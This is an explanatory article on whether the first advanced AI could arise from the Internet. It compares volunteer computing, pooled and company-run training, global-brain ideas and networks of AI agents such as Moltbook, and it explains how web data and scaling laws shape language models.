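# Could the First Advanced AI Arise on the Internet? Grid Computing, Technology Firms' Clouds and Web Data

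## What does it mean for a first AI to arise on the Internet?

The Internet is a worldwide system of linked computer networks. It carries the Web (the pages people open in a browser), email, video and the traffic between companies' machines. Since at least the early 1990s, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have expected the first very capable AI to arise from the Internet. They have had quite different events in mind, though, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

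Some of these writers imagine an unplanned route, in which nobody builds the AI and the network as a whole becomes intelligent at some point as it grows. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) listed networks that "wake up" as a possibility separate from AI that researchers construct. On the pooled route, people deliberately train an AI by joining machines that belong to many different owners over ordinary Internet links. On the company route, one large firm trains the AI in data centres (buildings that house many computers and the power and cooling equipment they need) that it owns or rents.

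The science-fiction writer David Brin, in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, separates the unplanned route, or "emergentist" AI, from designed and trained systems because it could appear by surprise, in a system that its makers never meant as a step towards a mind. The pooled and company routes both train a model on purpose, with much the same mathematics, but differ in who owns the machines and how fast the links between them are. An argument that a mind cannot emerge unplanned from the Internet therefore does not apply to pooled training, and slow home connections do not count against training in a data centre.

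Both pooled and company training use web data, so learning from web pages is not a separate, fourth route by which an AI could "come from the Internet." An operator can copy the text once, move it to wherever the chips are, and train with no live connection to the Web. Most of the model's knowledge would then come from the Internet, even if none of the computation took place there.

### Grid, volunteer and cloud computing

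Grid computing means joining computers in different places, often with different owners, to work on one large job. The name is an analogy with the electricity grid. Volunteer computing is grid computing on machines whose owners donate spare time, usually home computers that would otherwise sit idle. In cloud computing, a provider runs machines in its own data centres and rents them out. The few firms with the largest fleets of machines (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and usually Oracle) are called hyperscalers. A cloud customer sends instructions over the Internet, but the heavy traffic between machines stays inside the provider's buildings, on links far faster than a home Internet connection.

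SETI@home, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, is the classic volunteer network. It searched for radio signals from other civilisations. Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025) describe in *SETI@home* how the project split the work. The Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico recorded a band of radio frequencies onto disks, which went to Berkeley by post. A program there cut the recording into 256 narrower bands, and each band into 107-second stretches. A volunteer's computer fetched one of these pieces from a central server, searched it for suspicious signals, sent back a short list and fetched another. Participation peaked at about one million people after the launch in May 1999.

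The job suited the network because no computer needed another's results. The designers overlapped consecutive pieces by about 20 seconds so that a signal lasting about 13 seconds would always fall wholly inside at least one of them. If a volunteer switched off the machine, the server could give the piece to someone else without delaying the others. To catch wrong answers, the server sent each piece to two computers and, if their results differed, to a third.

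The pieces were also small relative to the processing they needed. Each held about 350 kilobytes and took several hours to process, according to *Building a scalable global data processing pipeline for large astronomical photometric datasets* (2015). A dial-up modem of the late 1990s could download that in about a minute. Network links were still a limit. The Berkeley group acknowledged in *Status of the UC-Berkeley SETI Efforts* (2011) that the approach gave it tremendous computing power but restricted how much data it could handle, and the search covered only a narrow slice of the radio spectrum.

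### How training works

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on adjustable numbers, the parameters. Large models have many billions of them. At the start the parameters are random and the output is nonsense. Training improves them by repeating one cycle:

1. The program takes a batch of examples. For a language model these are passages of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words).
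2. The model predicts each next token by giving a probability to every candidate. The less probability it gave to the token that really came next, the larger its error.
3. The program works out, for every parameter, which small change would reduce the error on this batch. The list of these changes is the gradient.
4. The program shifts every parameter a little in the direction that the gradient indicates. This is the update, and the next batch begins from the updated model.

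Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model tries tasks, and the program adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well.

One machine would take far too long, so many machines share each batch. In the simplest arrangement every machine holds a full copy of the model and calculates a gradient from its own share of the text. The machines then average their gradients and all make the same update:

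$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta \cdot \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_K}{K}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $g_1$ to $g_K$ for the changes that the $K$ machines calculated, and $\eta$ for the step size. (Textbooks usually write a minus sign, because they define the gradient as the direction in which the error grows.)

Suppose two machines hold copies of the same model, with a certain parameter at 0.50. Training on the text on one machine gives a change of +0.04, and training on the text on the other gives −0.02. If the machines average these changes, both copies move to 0.51. If they do not communicate, one copy moves to 0.54 and the other to 0.48, and each machine calculates its next change from a different model. After thousands of such steps, there are two models, each trained on half the text. Averaging them at the end usually fails if their parameters have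 become very different, because the effect of each parameter depends on all the others in its model.

This is where the comparison with SETI@home breaks down. A gradient contains one number for every parameter. For a model with one billion parameters, which is small by present standards, that comes to about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per number, or nearly 6,000 times the size of a SETI@home piece. And the simple method requires an exchange after every batch, where a SETI@home volunteer went hours between one download and the next. So the success of volunteer astronomy is weak evidence for the pooled route. What matters is whether machines can exchange much less, or much less often, and still end up with one good model. (Reinforcement learning is somewhat kinder to slow links, since separate machines can make separate attempts at a task. They still have to bring the lessons back into one model.)

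### Units of computing

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, while the speed of a machine is the number of FLOP it performs per second. Korpela and colleagues put the speed of the SETI@home network at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. At that speed, a network would perform about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a year.

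AI companies use many kinds of chips, so analysts add up their computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second on the short, 16-bit numbers common in AI training, which on paper matches the figure for all of SETI@home. The comparison is loose, because scientific programs tend to use longer numbers, on which the chip is slower, and because the Berkeley group's 2011 report gave a higher average of 3.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Still, a handful of AI chips would now match a volunteer network that ranked among the largest supercomputers of its day.

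### What would count as first

There is no agreed definition of "the first AI". One standard is human-level breadth, meaning that a system can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. A stricter standard is superhuman ability. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, wrote in the 1960s of a machine that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any human. Vinge himself wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

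Both thresholds are hard to apply. Current models outperform specialists in some fields and do worse than ordinary employees in others, so the same model can pass or fail depending on who picks the tests. Disagreements about which AI was first would therefore mostly be about definitions.

A more workable question is which route first produces a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Observers can check this at any date. In December 2026 the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked them in that order in November, with Gemini 4 Neon as Google's entry. All of them came by the company route, regardless of who owns the chips. However, this measure doesn't establish which route will first produce a system that meets a stricter standard.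 Such a system could, in principle, come by another route years from now.

### Google as the expected birthplace

In the 2000s, people who expected a technology firm to produce the first AI usually had Google in mind. Its search engine ran on a very large number of computers and worked from a stored copy of much of the Web, and its founders encouraged the idea. "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google," Larry Page told an interviewer in 2000 (in October, according to Fortune, 2025). In the transcript, the Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*, he reasoned that the ultimate search engine would understand everything on the Web and exactly what the user wanted. It could then answer any question, because almost everything is on the Web, and he considered that artificial intelligence. He also said, "We're nowhere near doing that now." According to O'Reilly's *Google Speaks*,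 he went further at Stanford in May 2002, saying that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete".

A much more dramatic remark has weaker support. In *Turing's Cathedral*, the historian George Dyson (2005) reported that one of his hosts at Google said of the company's book-scanning project, "We are scanning them to be read by an AI." The host is anonymous, and the remark may have been a joke. Someone raised it with a Google director at a conference the next month, and Boing Boing (2005) passed on the resulting news story, headlined "Google side-steps AI rumours".

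Dyson expected something closer to the unplanned route. He thought that once search engines had mapped the digital world, programs would start to act on the results and interact directly with one another, without a programmer specifying exactly where or when. The journalist John Battelle (2007), in *Larry Page on AI*, similarly wrote of AI emerging in Google's network through "brute computation". Google's founders instead described a product that engineers would improve step by step.

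Google's leaked internal documents from 2006, described by eWeek, included the goal of creating the world's top AI laboratory. In February 2007, Larry Page told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that some people at Google were "really trying to build artificial intelligence", according to *Google Founder* (2007), James Bowery's transcript of a video of the talk. *Larry Page Speaks About Marketing Great Ideas* (2007), a post on an unofficial blog about Google, has nearly the same words.

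Page also argued that the brain's algorithms are probably not very complicated. Human DNA includes the instructions for starting up a brain, he said, yet it compresses to about 600 megabytes, less than a modern operating system. He therefore expected AI to mostly take "a LOT of computation". This is shaky as a proof, because DNA needs a living cell to read it and does not contain what a person later learns. But his guess that most of the effort would go into computation has held up well, since the program that trains a large model is short and the computing it uses is enormous.

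Others at Google were less hopeful. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2007), who gave a talk there that spring, retold from memory a joke by Peter Norvig, the director of research, in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*. Norvig joked that Page had asked for work on human-level AI, so he had extended the planning software to 2030 and entered the project for that year. Sergey Brin, Page's co-founder, wrote in Google's *2008 Founders' Letter* that perfect search requires human-level AI, which many at the company believed was "still quite distant". But he credited growing data centres and very large data sets with bringing some old AI problems nearer to a solution. He gave the example of Google's translation service, which relied on large computer clusters and huge collections of text.

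Goertzel thought this was the wrong approach because he saw general intelligence as a deep conceptual problem that great programmers with masses of data would not solve. He predicted that if Google ever had such a system, it would buy it rather than build it. The leading systems of 2026 count against his first claim, since they came from large-scale engineering, data and computing. He was about half right on the second. Google started its own neural-network project, Google Brain, in 2011 and bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and the combined group now makes the Gemini models. Few people in the 2000s foresaw that two companies founded after 2014, neither of them a search company, would be slightly ahead of Google.

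## Could the Internet become intelligent without anyone training it?

Few of the writers associated with the idea of an unplanned Internet AI expected one to appear without anyone building it. Some counted the network's users as part of the mind, and others planned to supply the AI software themselves.

Vinge listed large networks "and their associated users" among the routes to superhuman intelligence. He treated the Internet as a case of intelligence amplification, meaning technology that makes people more capable. His example was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups where administrators helped one another. He thought the computer systems of the day would have broken under their own complexity without the administrators' "group mind". He thought the Internet was advancing faster than any other amplification project on his list and might bring about superhuman intelligence before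 anything else did.

In a 2011 interview on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, defined the "global brain" as the collective intelligence of everyone on the planet, together with the machines that help them process information. He thought no designer could specify such a system in full, but people could contribute parts of it, as they had with Wikipedia.

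Goertzel's essay *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, from about 1996, predicted a "global Web mind" that would at first exist separately from people. He wrote that an arbitrary collection of programs was no more likely to become one than pieces of cortex wired together at random were to become a working brain. In *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2001), he therefore proposed to seed the network with purpose-built software, the Webmind AI Engine and a platform called Webworld. He hoped for a system running on tens of millions of home computers. *History and Current Status of the Webmind AI Engine Project* describes a serious attempt to create a truly intelligent program in the short term. Because this was an engineering project that would have run on the Internet, it is closer to the pooled route than to a network becoming intelligent on its own.

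In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the Internet could become more than the backbone of a loosely connected collective of people and organisations. He found it conceivable that a web-based system with every resource except "one crucial ingredient" could "blaze up with superintelligence" once that ingredient arrived. Whether such a system would arise by accident depends almost entirely on what the ingredient is. If it is a method of learning, whoever adds it is building an AI on purpose.

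### The Global Brain Argument

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, gives the idea its most explicit form. Her argument has four premises:

1. AI improves until there are "hyperintelligent" systems. These may be superintelligent, or they may be "savants" that far exceed people in some respects and fall short in others.
2. At least one such system becomes a global brain, with an integrated worldwide presence on the Internet that includes or works with the leading apps and search engines.
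3. People join it in a two-way loop, through brain implants or merely through their phones.
4. If all of this happens, the people who have joined are part of a global brain.

Schneider concludes that these people become part of a global brain. She thinks savants already exist, as large language models, and that people are already connected in the relevant way, so her argument depends mainly on Premise 2. She thinks this premise is hard to check today, because such a system could have hidden capacities, but is likely to come true within five to ten years.

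She defines a global brain as a complex adaptive system, like an economy. Its parts adapt to one another, control is at least partly decentralised, and the whole can behave in ways that surprise someone who knows the rules governing the parts. An organisation may control it (she calls this "leashed in"), or it may form and pursue its own goals. Her main example is Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose search, mail, maps and documents already share data and increasingly share AI models.

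The argument is about how people could end up inside an intelligent system. It offers little support for a network becoming intelligent without training, because the intelligence comes from the company-trained models in premise 1. A leashed-in Alphabet brain would come from the company route.

### Consciousness, capability and collective ability

Talk of the Internet "waking up" confuses three separate things: consciousness, or whether the network experiences anything; capability, or what the network can do without people doing the thinking; and collective ability, or what people can do with the network's help.

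In the IEET interview, Heylighen divided consciousness further, into subjective experience, critical awareness of one's own thinking, and a "global workspace" through which the brain presents one difficult problem to all its specialised parts at once. He saw no particular reason for a global brain to develop such a workspace, since billions of people and computers can work on many problems in parallel. Goertzel, his interviewer, suspected that a problem much harder than any person could solve might force one to develop. Neither answer would settle how capable the network is, because a system could prove theorems without experiencing anything, and experience alone wouldn't make it good at mathematics.

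The Internet has raised people's collective ability, and Heylighen regards human culture as a slower collective intelligence that existed long before the Internet. But if every editor left Wikipedia, it would become a large store of text that nobody corrects. Only capability matters to the question of which route first produces a leading AI system, so a fair test would measure what the machines can do without people.

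### The argument from size

Arguments that the Internet could become intelligent have usually started from its size. The brain is a huge number of simple units joined by links, and so is the Internet, so with enough units and links the Internet might think too. In a 1996 essay, Goertzel put the number of neurons in the brain between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>13</sup> and estimated that a workstation could simulate hundreds of very simplified ones. He concluded that no single machine had nearly enough power to simulate a brain, but that all the computers on the Web together did. Each web page that contained a program could serve as a neuron, or better, as a cluster of neurons, and each link as a synapse, the junction through which one neuron influences another.

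His figures don't quite support him. At 500 simplified neurons per workstation, the low estimate for the brain requires 200 million workstations and the high one 20 billion, far more than were online in 1996. If an accurate model of one neuron takes a whole workstation, as he thought it might, the requirement rises to at least 100 billion. But this objection only concerns dates, because computers have since multiplied and become much faster, and the Internet of 2026 contains far more computing power than his estimates required.

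Goertzel's second reason to prefer the network was that the Web gets new machines all the time, while a single purpose-built machine ages. Suppose engineers start building a machine in 1996 from 100,000 of the best chips, and take three years. If chip speed doubles every eighteen months, the machine is only as powerful as 25,000 of the newest chips by 1999, and about 6,500 by 2002. But home computers age just as much, and an owner of data centres can also replace chips in stages.

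The more serious problem is that size alone does not produce intelligence. A language model has as many parameters before training as after it, and all of its ability comes from the changes that training makes to them. Goertzel suggested that intelligent systems have thresholds, below which a process is hopelessly inefficient and above which it works well. That may be right, and larger models do generally learn more, but his claim is about systems that already have a learning process. It gives no reason to expect such a process to appear once enough machines are connected.

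The Internet's links are also not much like synapses, which change with use. A router, the device that directs traffic, passes data along without altering it. A link between web pages stays as its author wrote it. Some parts of the Internet change with use, such as the systems that recommend videos or products, but companies built and trained those for a purpose.

### What would teach the network?

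A training run has an objective, feedback from the gradient, and shared parameters that serve as fast memory. An untrained Internet would need a substitute for each.

The Internet has no overall objective. The rules that computers follow to exchange data are designed to deliver it, which a network can do perfectly without understanding any of it. The Web is a kind of shared memory, but it is slow and scattered. For a single system to use much of it at once, somebody has to copy it into one place, as search and AI companies do.

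Feedback is the hardest of these to replace. If the network as a whole produced a good answer to some question, something would have to determine which of its billions of machines and links should change as a result, and in what direction. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and it is already difficult in small groups. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine AI agents, all running the same language model, on one shared score. (An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions.) They gave the same share of credit to every token the team wrote. This worked, but it took very large batches of attempts, and they say it is unclear whether the method alone would scale to hundreds of agents. A single score spread over the whole Internet would be a far weaker signal.

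The best reply is that competition could replace training. Useful programs attract users and money, useless ones disappear, and the population of programs gradually improves without anyone directing it. Heylighen's historical review, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, uses this kind of selection to explain how selfish individuals could organise themselves into a more intelligent system. Bostrom himself points out that blind evolution has already produced human intelligence.

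Selection provides much less information than a gradient, though. Picking the best of 1,000 variants yields about ten bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can single out one item in a thousand. One gradient for a large model contains billions of numbers, and although many of them are noisy or redundant, the difference is still enormous. Evolution made up for this with a vast number of organisms that copied themselves with small variations over billions of years. Most programs on the Internet don't reproduce this way. People write them, and other people decide which to keep. Bostrom adds that evolution guided by a human programmer should produce intelligence far more efficiently than blind evolution, which makes the unplanned route less likely to come first.

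Market prices provide better feedback than survival alone. When the price of a translation service falls, its owner can infer that something about it needs to change, but not which parameter to alter, so the owner hires engineers or trains a new model. In practice, competition puts pressure on the companies that build AI, and they respond by training better models.

Some researchers don't think intelligence requires an objective. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute, whose work Goertzel (2015) describes, see intelligence as open-ended self-organisation in close contact with a changing environment, not as the pursuit of reward. If they are right, the lack of a single objective doesn't rule out an intelligent Internet. But a self-organising network would still have to solve problems that existing AI systems can't, and nothing on the untrained Internet has done so.

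### Networks of AI agents

Since about 2025 the idea has returned in a stronger form, in which the parts are AI agents that are already quite capable. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a group of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They call this outcome "patchwork AGI", and define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform.

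Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of AI agents producing a financial report. One agent divides up the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts figures such as revenue from them, and a fourth runs code to find trends. The first agent then writes the summary. The researchers argue that the best models cost too much for most jobs, so cheaper specialists multiply, and common standards let these specialists find and hire one another. General ability might then build up gradually, or arrive suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for handing out tasks. It might even arise without a coordinator. To detect it, they would look for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects.

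This route is coherent and avoids most of the objections above, because the agents already have their abilities. But the example is less convincing than it was in 2025, because a single current model with a search tool and a code tool can do all four jobs.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, also from Google DeepMind, discuss the next step, from human-level systems to superintelligence. They compare groups of agents to companies and research institutes, which achieve things no individual could, and they think such groups might arise by design or from markets in AI services. Agents have some advantages over employees, since they can be copies of one model and can exchange information very quickly. But Genewein and colleagues describe the specialisation in today's groups as often superficial, with a general model given a different prompt and role. The gains often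 come from doing work in parallel. They leave open how much more than that a group of near-identical models can achieve.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) goes further and treats all intelligence as social. It points to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which simulate something like a conversation between several viewpoints while working on a problem. This behavior increased when reinforcement learning rewarded models for accurate answers, so it is a product of training.

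### Two million agents on a forum

The closest thing to a direct test is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents and no human users, though *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) mentions debates about human presence on the site. Nobody assigned the agents a common task or made them answer each other.

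In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used their own agents to post problems with known answers on Moltbook. They counted the society as collectively intelligent only if it did better than its best member alone. The hardest problems were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test at the edge of expert knowledge. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. On Moltbook, at least one comment had the right answer for 0.19% of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14%.

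The main reason is that 98.4% of the questions received no comments. On the 35 that received comments, discussion produced 3 correct answers, while the two models alone produced 5 and 7. That sample is too small to show that discussion makes agents worse, but it shows no gain.

Most of the easier tasks also went unanswered. Li and colleagues posted 103 school-level arithmetic problems and spread the necessary facts over several comments. The site's regular agents didn't reply to 93 of them. Of the 12 replies that attempted a solution, 11 were correct, so the agents could combine information from others when they tried. In 50 threads that only asked for the next number in a sequence, 35 got no reply, and 6 of the 17 comments on the others gave the correct number.

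Moltbook is good evidence that connecting many agents isn't enough to make a network intelligent, even when the agents are capable. It is weaker evidence about agent networks in general, because nothing on the site rewarded an agent for solving a problem. An agent market with real payments could behave very differently.

Other studies of the site found more signs of social life. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced the norms of their communities. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* reports many of the statistical regularities found in human communities. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that most of this is a shallow imitation of how people behave online. Either way, a group can have norms and popular members without being any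 better at solving problems.

### Why more agents help less and less

Even willing agents run into problems as their number grows. If every agent reads what every other agent writes, ten agents have 90 messages to read in each round, a hundred have 9,900, and two million have about four trillion. A very large network therefore has to leave most messages unread or find a way to decide who reads what. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that in groups of agents running one model, the amount of text used grew with the square of the group's size, while performance first rose and then fell. On abstract algebra and formal logic, extra agents mostly hurt performance, and accuracy for one model dropped by 27.45% between one agent and eight.

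Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. The textbook formula for averaging correlated estimates shows how much this matters:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent agents that would be equally informative. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred agents are as informative as 4.8 independent ones, and adding more agents cannot raise that figure above a ceiling of 5. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fits a related law to real teams, so a small trial can indicate whether more agents would still add independent evidence. Mixing different models may raise the ceiling, which is a point in favour of a patchwork from many companies.

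Training for teamwork helps too. Zarov and colleagues gave their model a message board and let one agent, the "CEO", hire up to eight others. The full team scored 39.0% on a set of olympiad-level mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. The team did better on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. But a single agent that could write as much text as the whole team achieved about four fifths of the gain. The team's clearest advantage was speed, since its estimated time was only about a third of the single agent's.

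They also put two other models, without this training, into the same kind of team. Each scored lower in the team than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. One had the same base model as the trained team, which suggests the training made much of the difference.

Even the trained agents cooperated reliably only when they could punish each other. Zarov and colleagues had them play a game in which everyone gains if all pay into a common pot, but each player does better by letting the others pay. Without punishment, contributions peaked at 81% of the agents' money midway through training and ended at around half. When players could punish those who contributed too little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

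A much larger group, with around 10,000 agents running at once, produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But according to Zarov and colleagues, researchers chose which version of the problem each group received, moved agents between problems and carried insights from one group to another. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so it is impossible to say how much the number of agents contributed. Agents can sometimes organise themselves without being told to. In a test by Anthropic, a hundred agents with only messaging tools settled into two tiers, with about a dozen acting as sub-leaders, although people had still given them their task.

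How this balance will shift is uncertain. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) leaves open when a group beats one strong model with tools. Zarov and colleagues cite a comparison of 260 set-ups, which found that coordination helps less as the single agent gets stronger. If that holds, each new leading model will be harder for a patchwork of weaker agents to beat.

### The models inside the network

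Every agent in these studies runs on a language model that somebody trained. On Moltbook, the most capable and commonly used models included some from OpenAI and Anthropic, and without such models the site would be an empty forum. A network of agents could still be the first to reach a level of ability that no single model has, but it would be a new way of using trained models. The company with the best model can also run thousands of copies in its own data centres, where they communicate faster and all work for that company.

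Working together over a network doesn't usually make the agents' underlying models more capable, either. In most agent systems, the models' parameters stay fixed while the agents work. Other agents can look up what they discover in notes, code and messages, but a model has to be trained again with those records in its data to learn from them.

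## How much can an AI learn from web data alone?

The language models inside those agent networks learned mostly from web pages. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, provides the largest public copy of the Web for free. Since 2007 it has copied parts of the Web with a crawler, a program that saves a page and then follows its links to others. Its archive holds over 300 billion pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week crawl that collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (roughly, websites). About a third of the addresses were new to the archive.

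### From a crawl to a training set

Raw web crawls make poor training data because they are full of menus, advertisements, spam and copies of the same page. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they turned 96 crawls into FineWeb, an open collection of English text. They tested each step by training small models that differed only in their training data.

Common Crawl supplies a text-only version of each page, but it keeps a lot of menu text, so they first extracted the text from the raw pages with a stricter program. They then removed adult sites, pages that a classifier did not recognise as English, and pages with too much repetition.

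Then came the duplicates. Comparing every page with every other would take far too long, so they used a method called MinHash. The program cuts each page into overlapping runs of five words, calculates 112 short fingerprints from them, and sorts these into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If $s$ is the share of five-word runs that two pages have in common, the chance of catching the pair is

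$$1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

This comes to 77% for pages with three quarters of their runs in common, and only 5% for pages with half.

Removing more duplicates did not always help. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them were hardly better than models trained with the duplicates included. In one crawl from 2013, the 10% of the text they kept was worse than the 90% they removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They got better results by removing duplicates within each crawl separately. Finally, they dropped pages with signs of poor quality, such as very few lines ending in punctuation.

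| Stage | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction and basic filters | 36 trillion |
| Duplicates removed within each crawl | 20 trillion |
| Further quality rules (FineWeb) | 15 trillion |
| Only educational pages (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

To build FineWeb-Edu, a subset of the web dataset FineWeb, researchers had the language model Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They trained a classifier that uses much less computation to imitate those grades, then kept the pages it graded 3 or higher. A small model trained on those pages scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, compared with 33% for the same model trained on FineWeb.

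The other widely used open set is DCLM-Baseline. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, extracted 240 trillion tokens from every crawl before 2023 and kept 3.8 trillion, or about 1.6%. In their tests, a 7-billion-parameter model scored between 35% and 44% on MMLU depending only on the quality filter. The best filter was a simple classifier that selected pages resembling either answers to instructions or popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

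Researchers also tried selecting training data by PageRank, the measure of a page's importance on which Google built its search engine. Keeping only the top fifth of pages by PageRank produced slightly worse models than not using it. A good ranking for search therefore doesn't necessarily select good text for training, which weakens one reason people had for expecting Google to build advanced AI first.

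Developers still use these datasets. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose training mix of about 450 billion tokens is roughly 80% web data and includes DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu.

### What predicting the next token teaches

In pre-training, a model's error on each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is 0 if that probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. Nobody tells the model what grammar or a fact is, but a model that hasn't learned grammar and facts makes larger errors.

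In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a program that uses only the previous word will predict "is" after "cabinet". To predict "are", a model has to connect the verb with "keys". Prediction can also depend on facts, since grammar does not make "Paris" more likely than "Madrid" after "The capital of France is".

The best way to predict the next token in some text is to calculate it. If a page says that there are 17 boxes of 24 eggs each, the total further down will be 408. The Web contains too many different calculations for a model to store them all. Parameters that carry out multiplication reduce the model's error on all such pages, including ones it has never seen.

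The resulting skills are useful for much more than completing web pages, because people can phrase most tasks as text to continue. Penedo and colleagues give the example of a sentence followed by "translated to French is..."

Web data provides an uneven training signal. Only a tiny share of tokens depends on a calculation, so the gradient contains much less information about arithmetic than about common phrases. The model also learns to predict what people write, whether or not it's true. If many pages repeat a misconception, repeating it lowers the model's prediction error.

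### From YouTube images to text

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) was an early large demonstration that a network could learn from unlabelled web data. Google ran the project with Stanford and presented it at a conference in 2012. The team took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with 1 billion parameters to compress and reconstruct each picture. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total.

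Nobody had marked which frames contained faces, but the response of one artificial neuron in the trained network distinguished faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%. When the researchers removed the frames with faces and retrained the network, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, so the network had learned about faces from the videos. Other neurons reacted to cat faces and human bodies.

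The network could not name the objects in pictures, though, until the researchers trained it further on labelled ones. It then classified 15.8% of pictures correctly among 22,000 categories, a relative improvement of 70% on the previous best result.

Training on text overtook this approach as a route to general ability because web text already contains names, explanations, questions and answers. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. For GPT-3, in 2020, it added filtered text from Common Crawl. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. No one had to label the text first, and the model could attempt new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

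### How error falls with parameters and text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at Google DeepMind's predecessor, DeepMind, to find out how large a model should be and how much text it should see. They fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the average error per token, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is that from its limited training text.

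Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the program used to fit the original constants had stopped too early, and that the published values were rounded in a way that biased the predictions. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a separate fit for C4, a cleaned set of English web pages: $E \approx 1.869$, $A \approx 521$, $B \approx 1{,}488$ and $\alpha = \beta \approx 0.3527$.

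These constants can be tried on two DeepMind models that used about the same amount of computing, Gopher and the smaller Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Extra error from model size | 0.048 | 0.078 |
| Extra error from limited text | 0.133 | 0.077 |
| Predicted total error | 2.050 | 2.025 |

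Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla's total error is only 0.025 lower, but this is about a seventh of the error that more parameters or text could remove. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher.

The formula also produces the well-known rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The computing a run needs grows with $N$ times $D$, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the error is lowest where the last two terms are equal, which gives

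$$\frac{D}{N} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha} = \left(\frac{1{,}488}{521}\right)^{2.835} \approx 20$$

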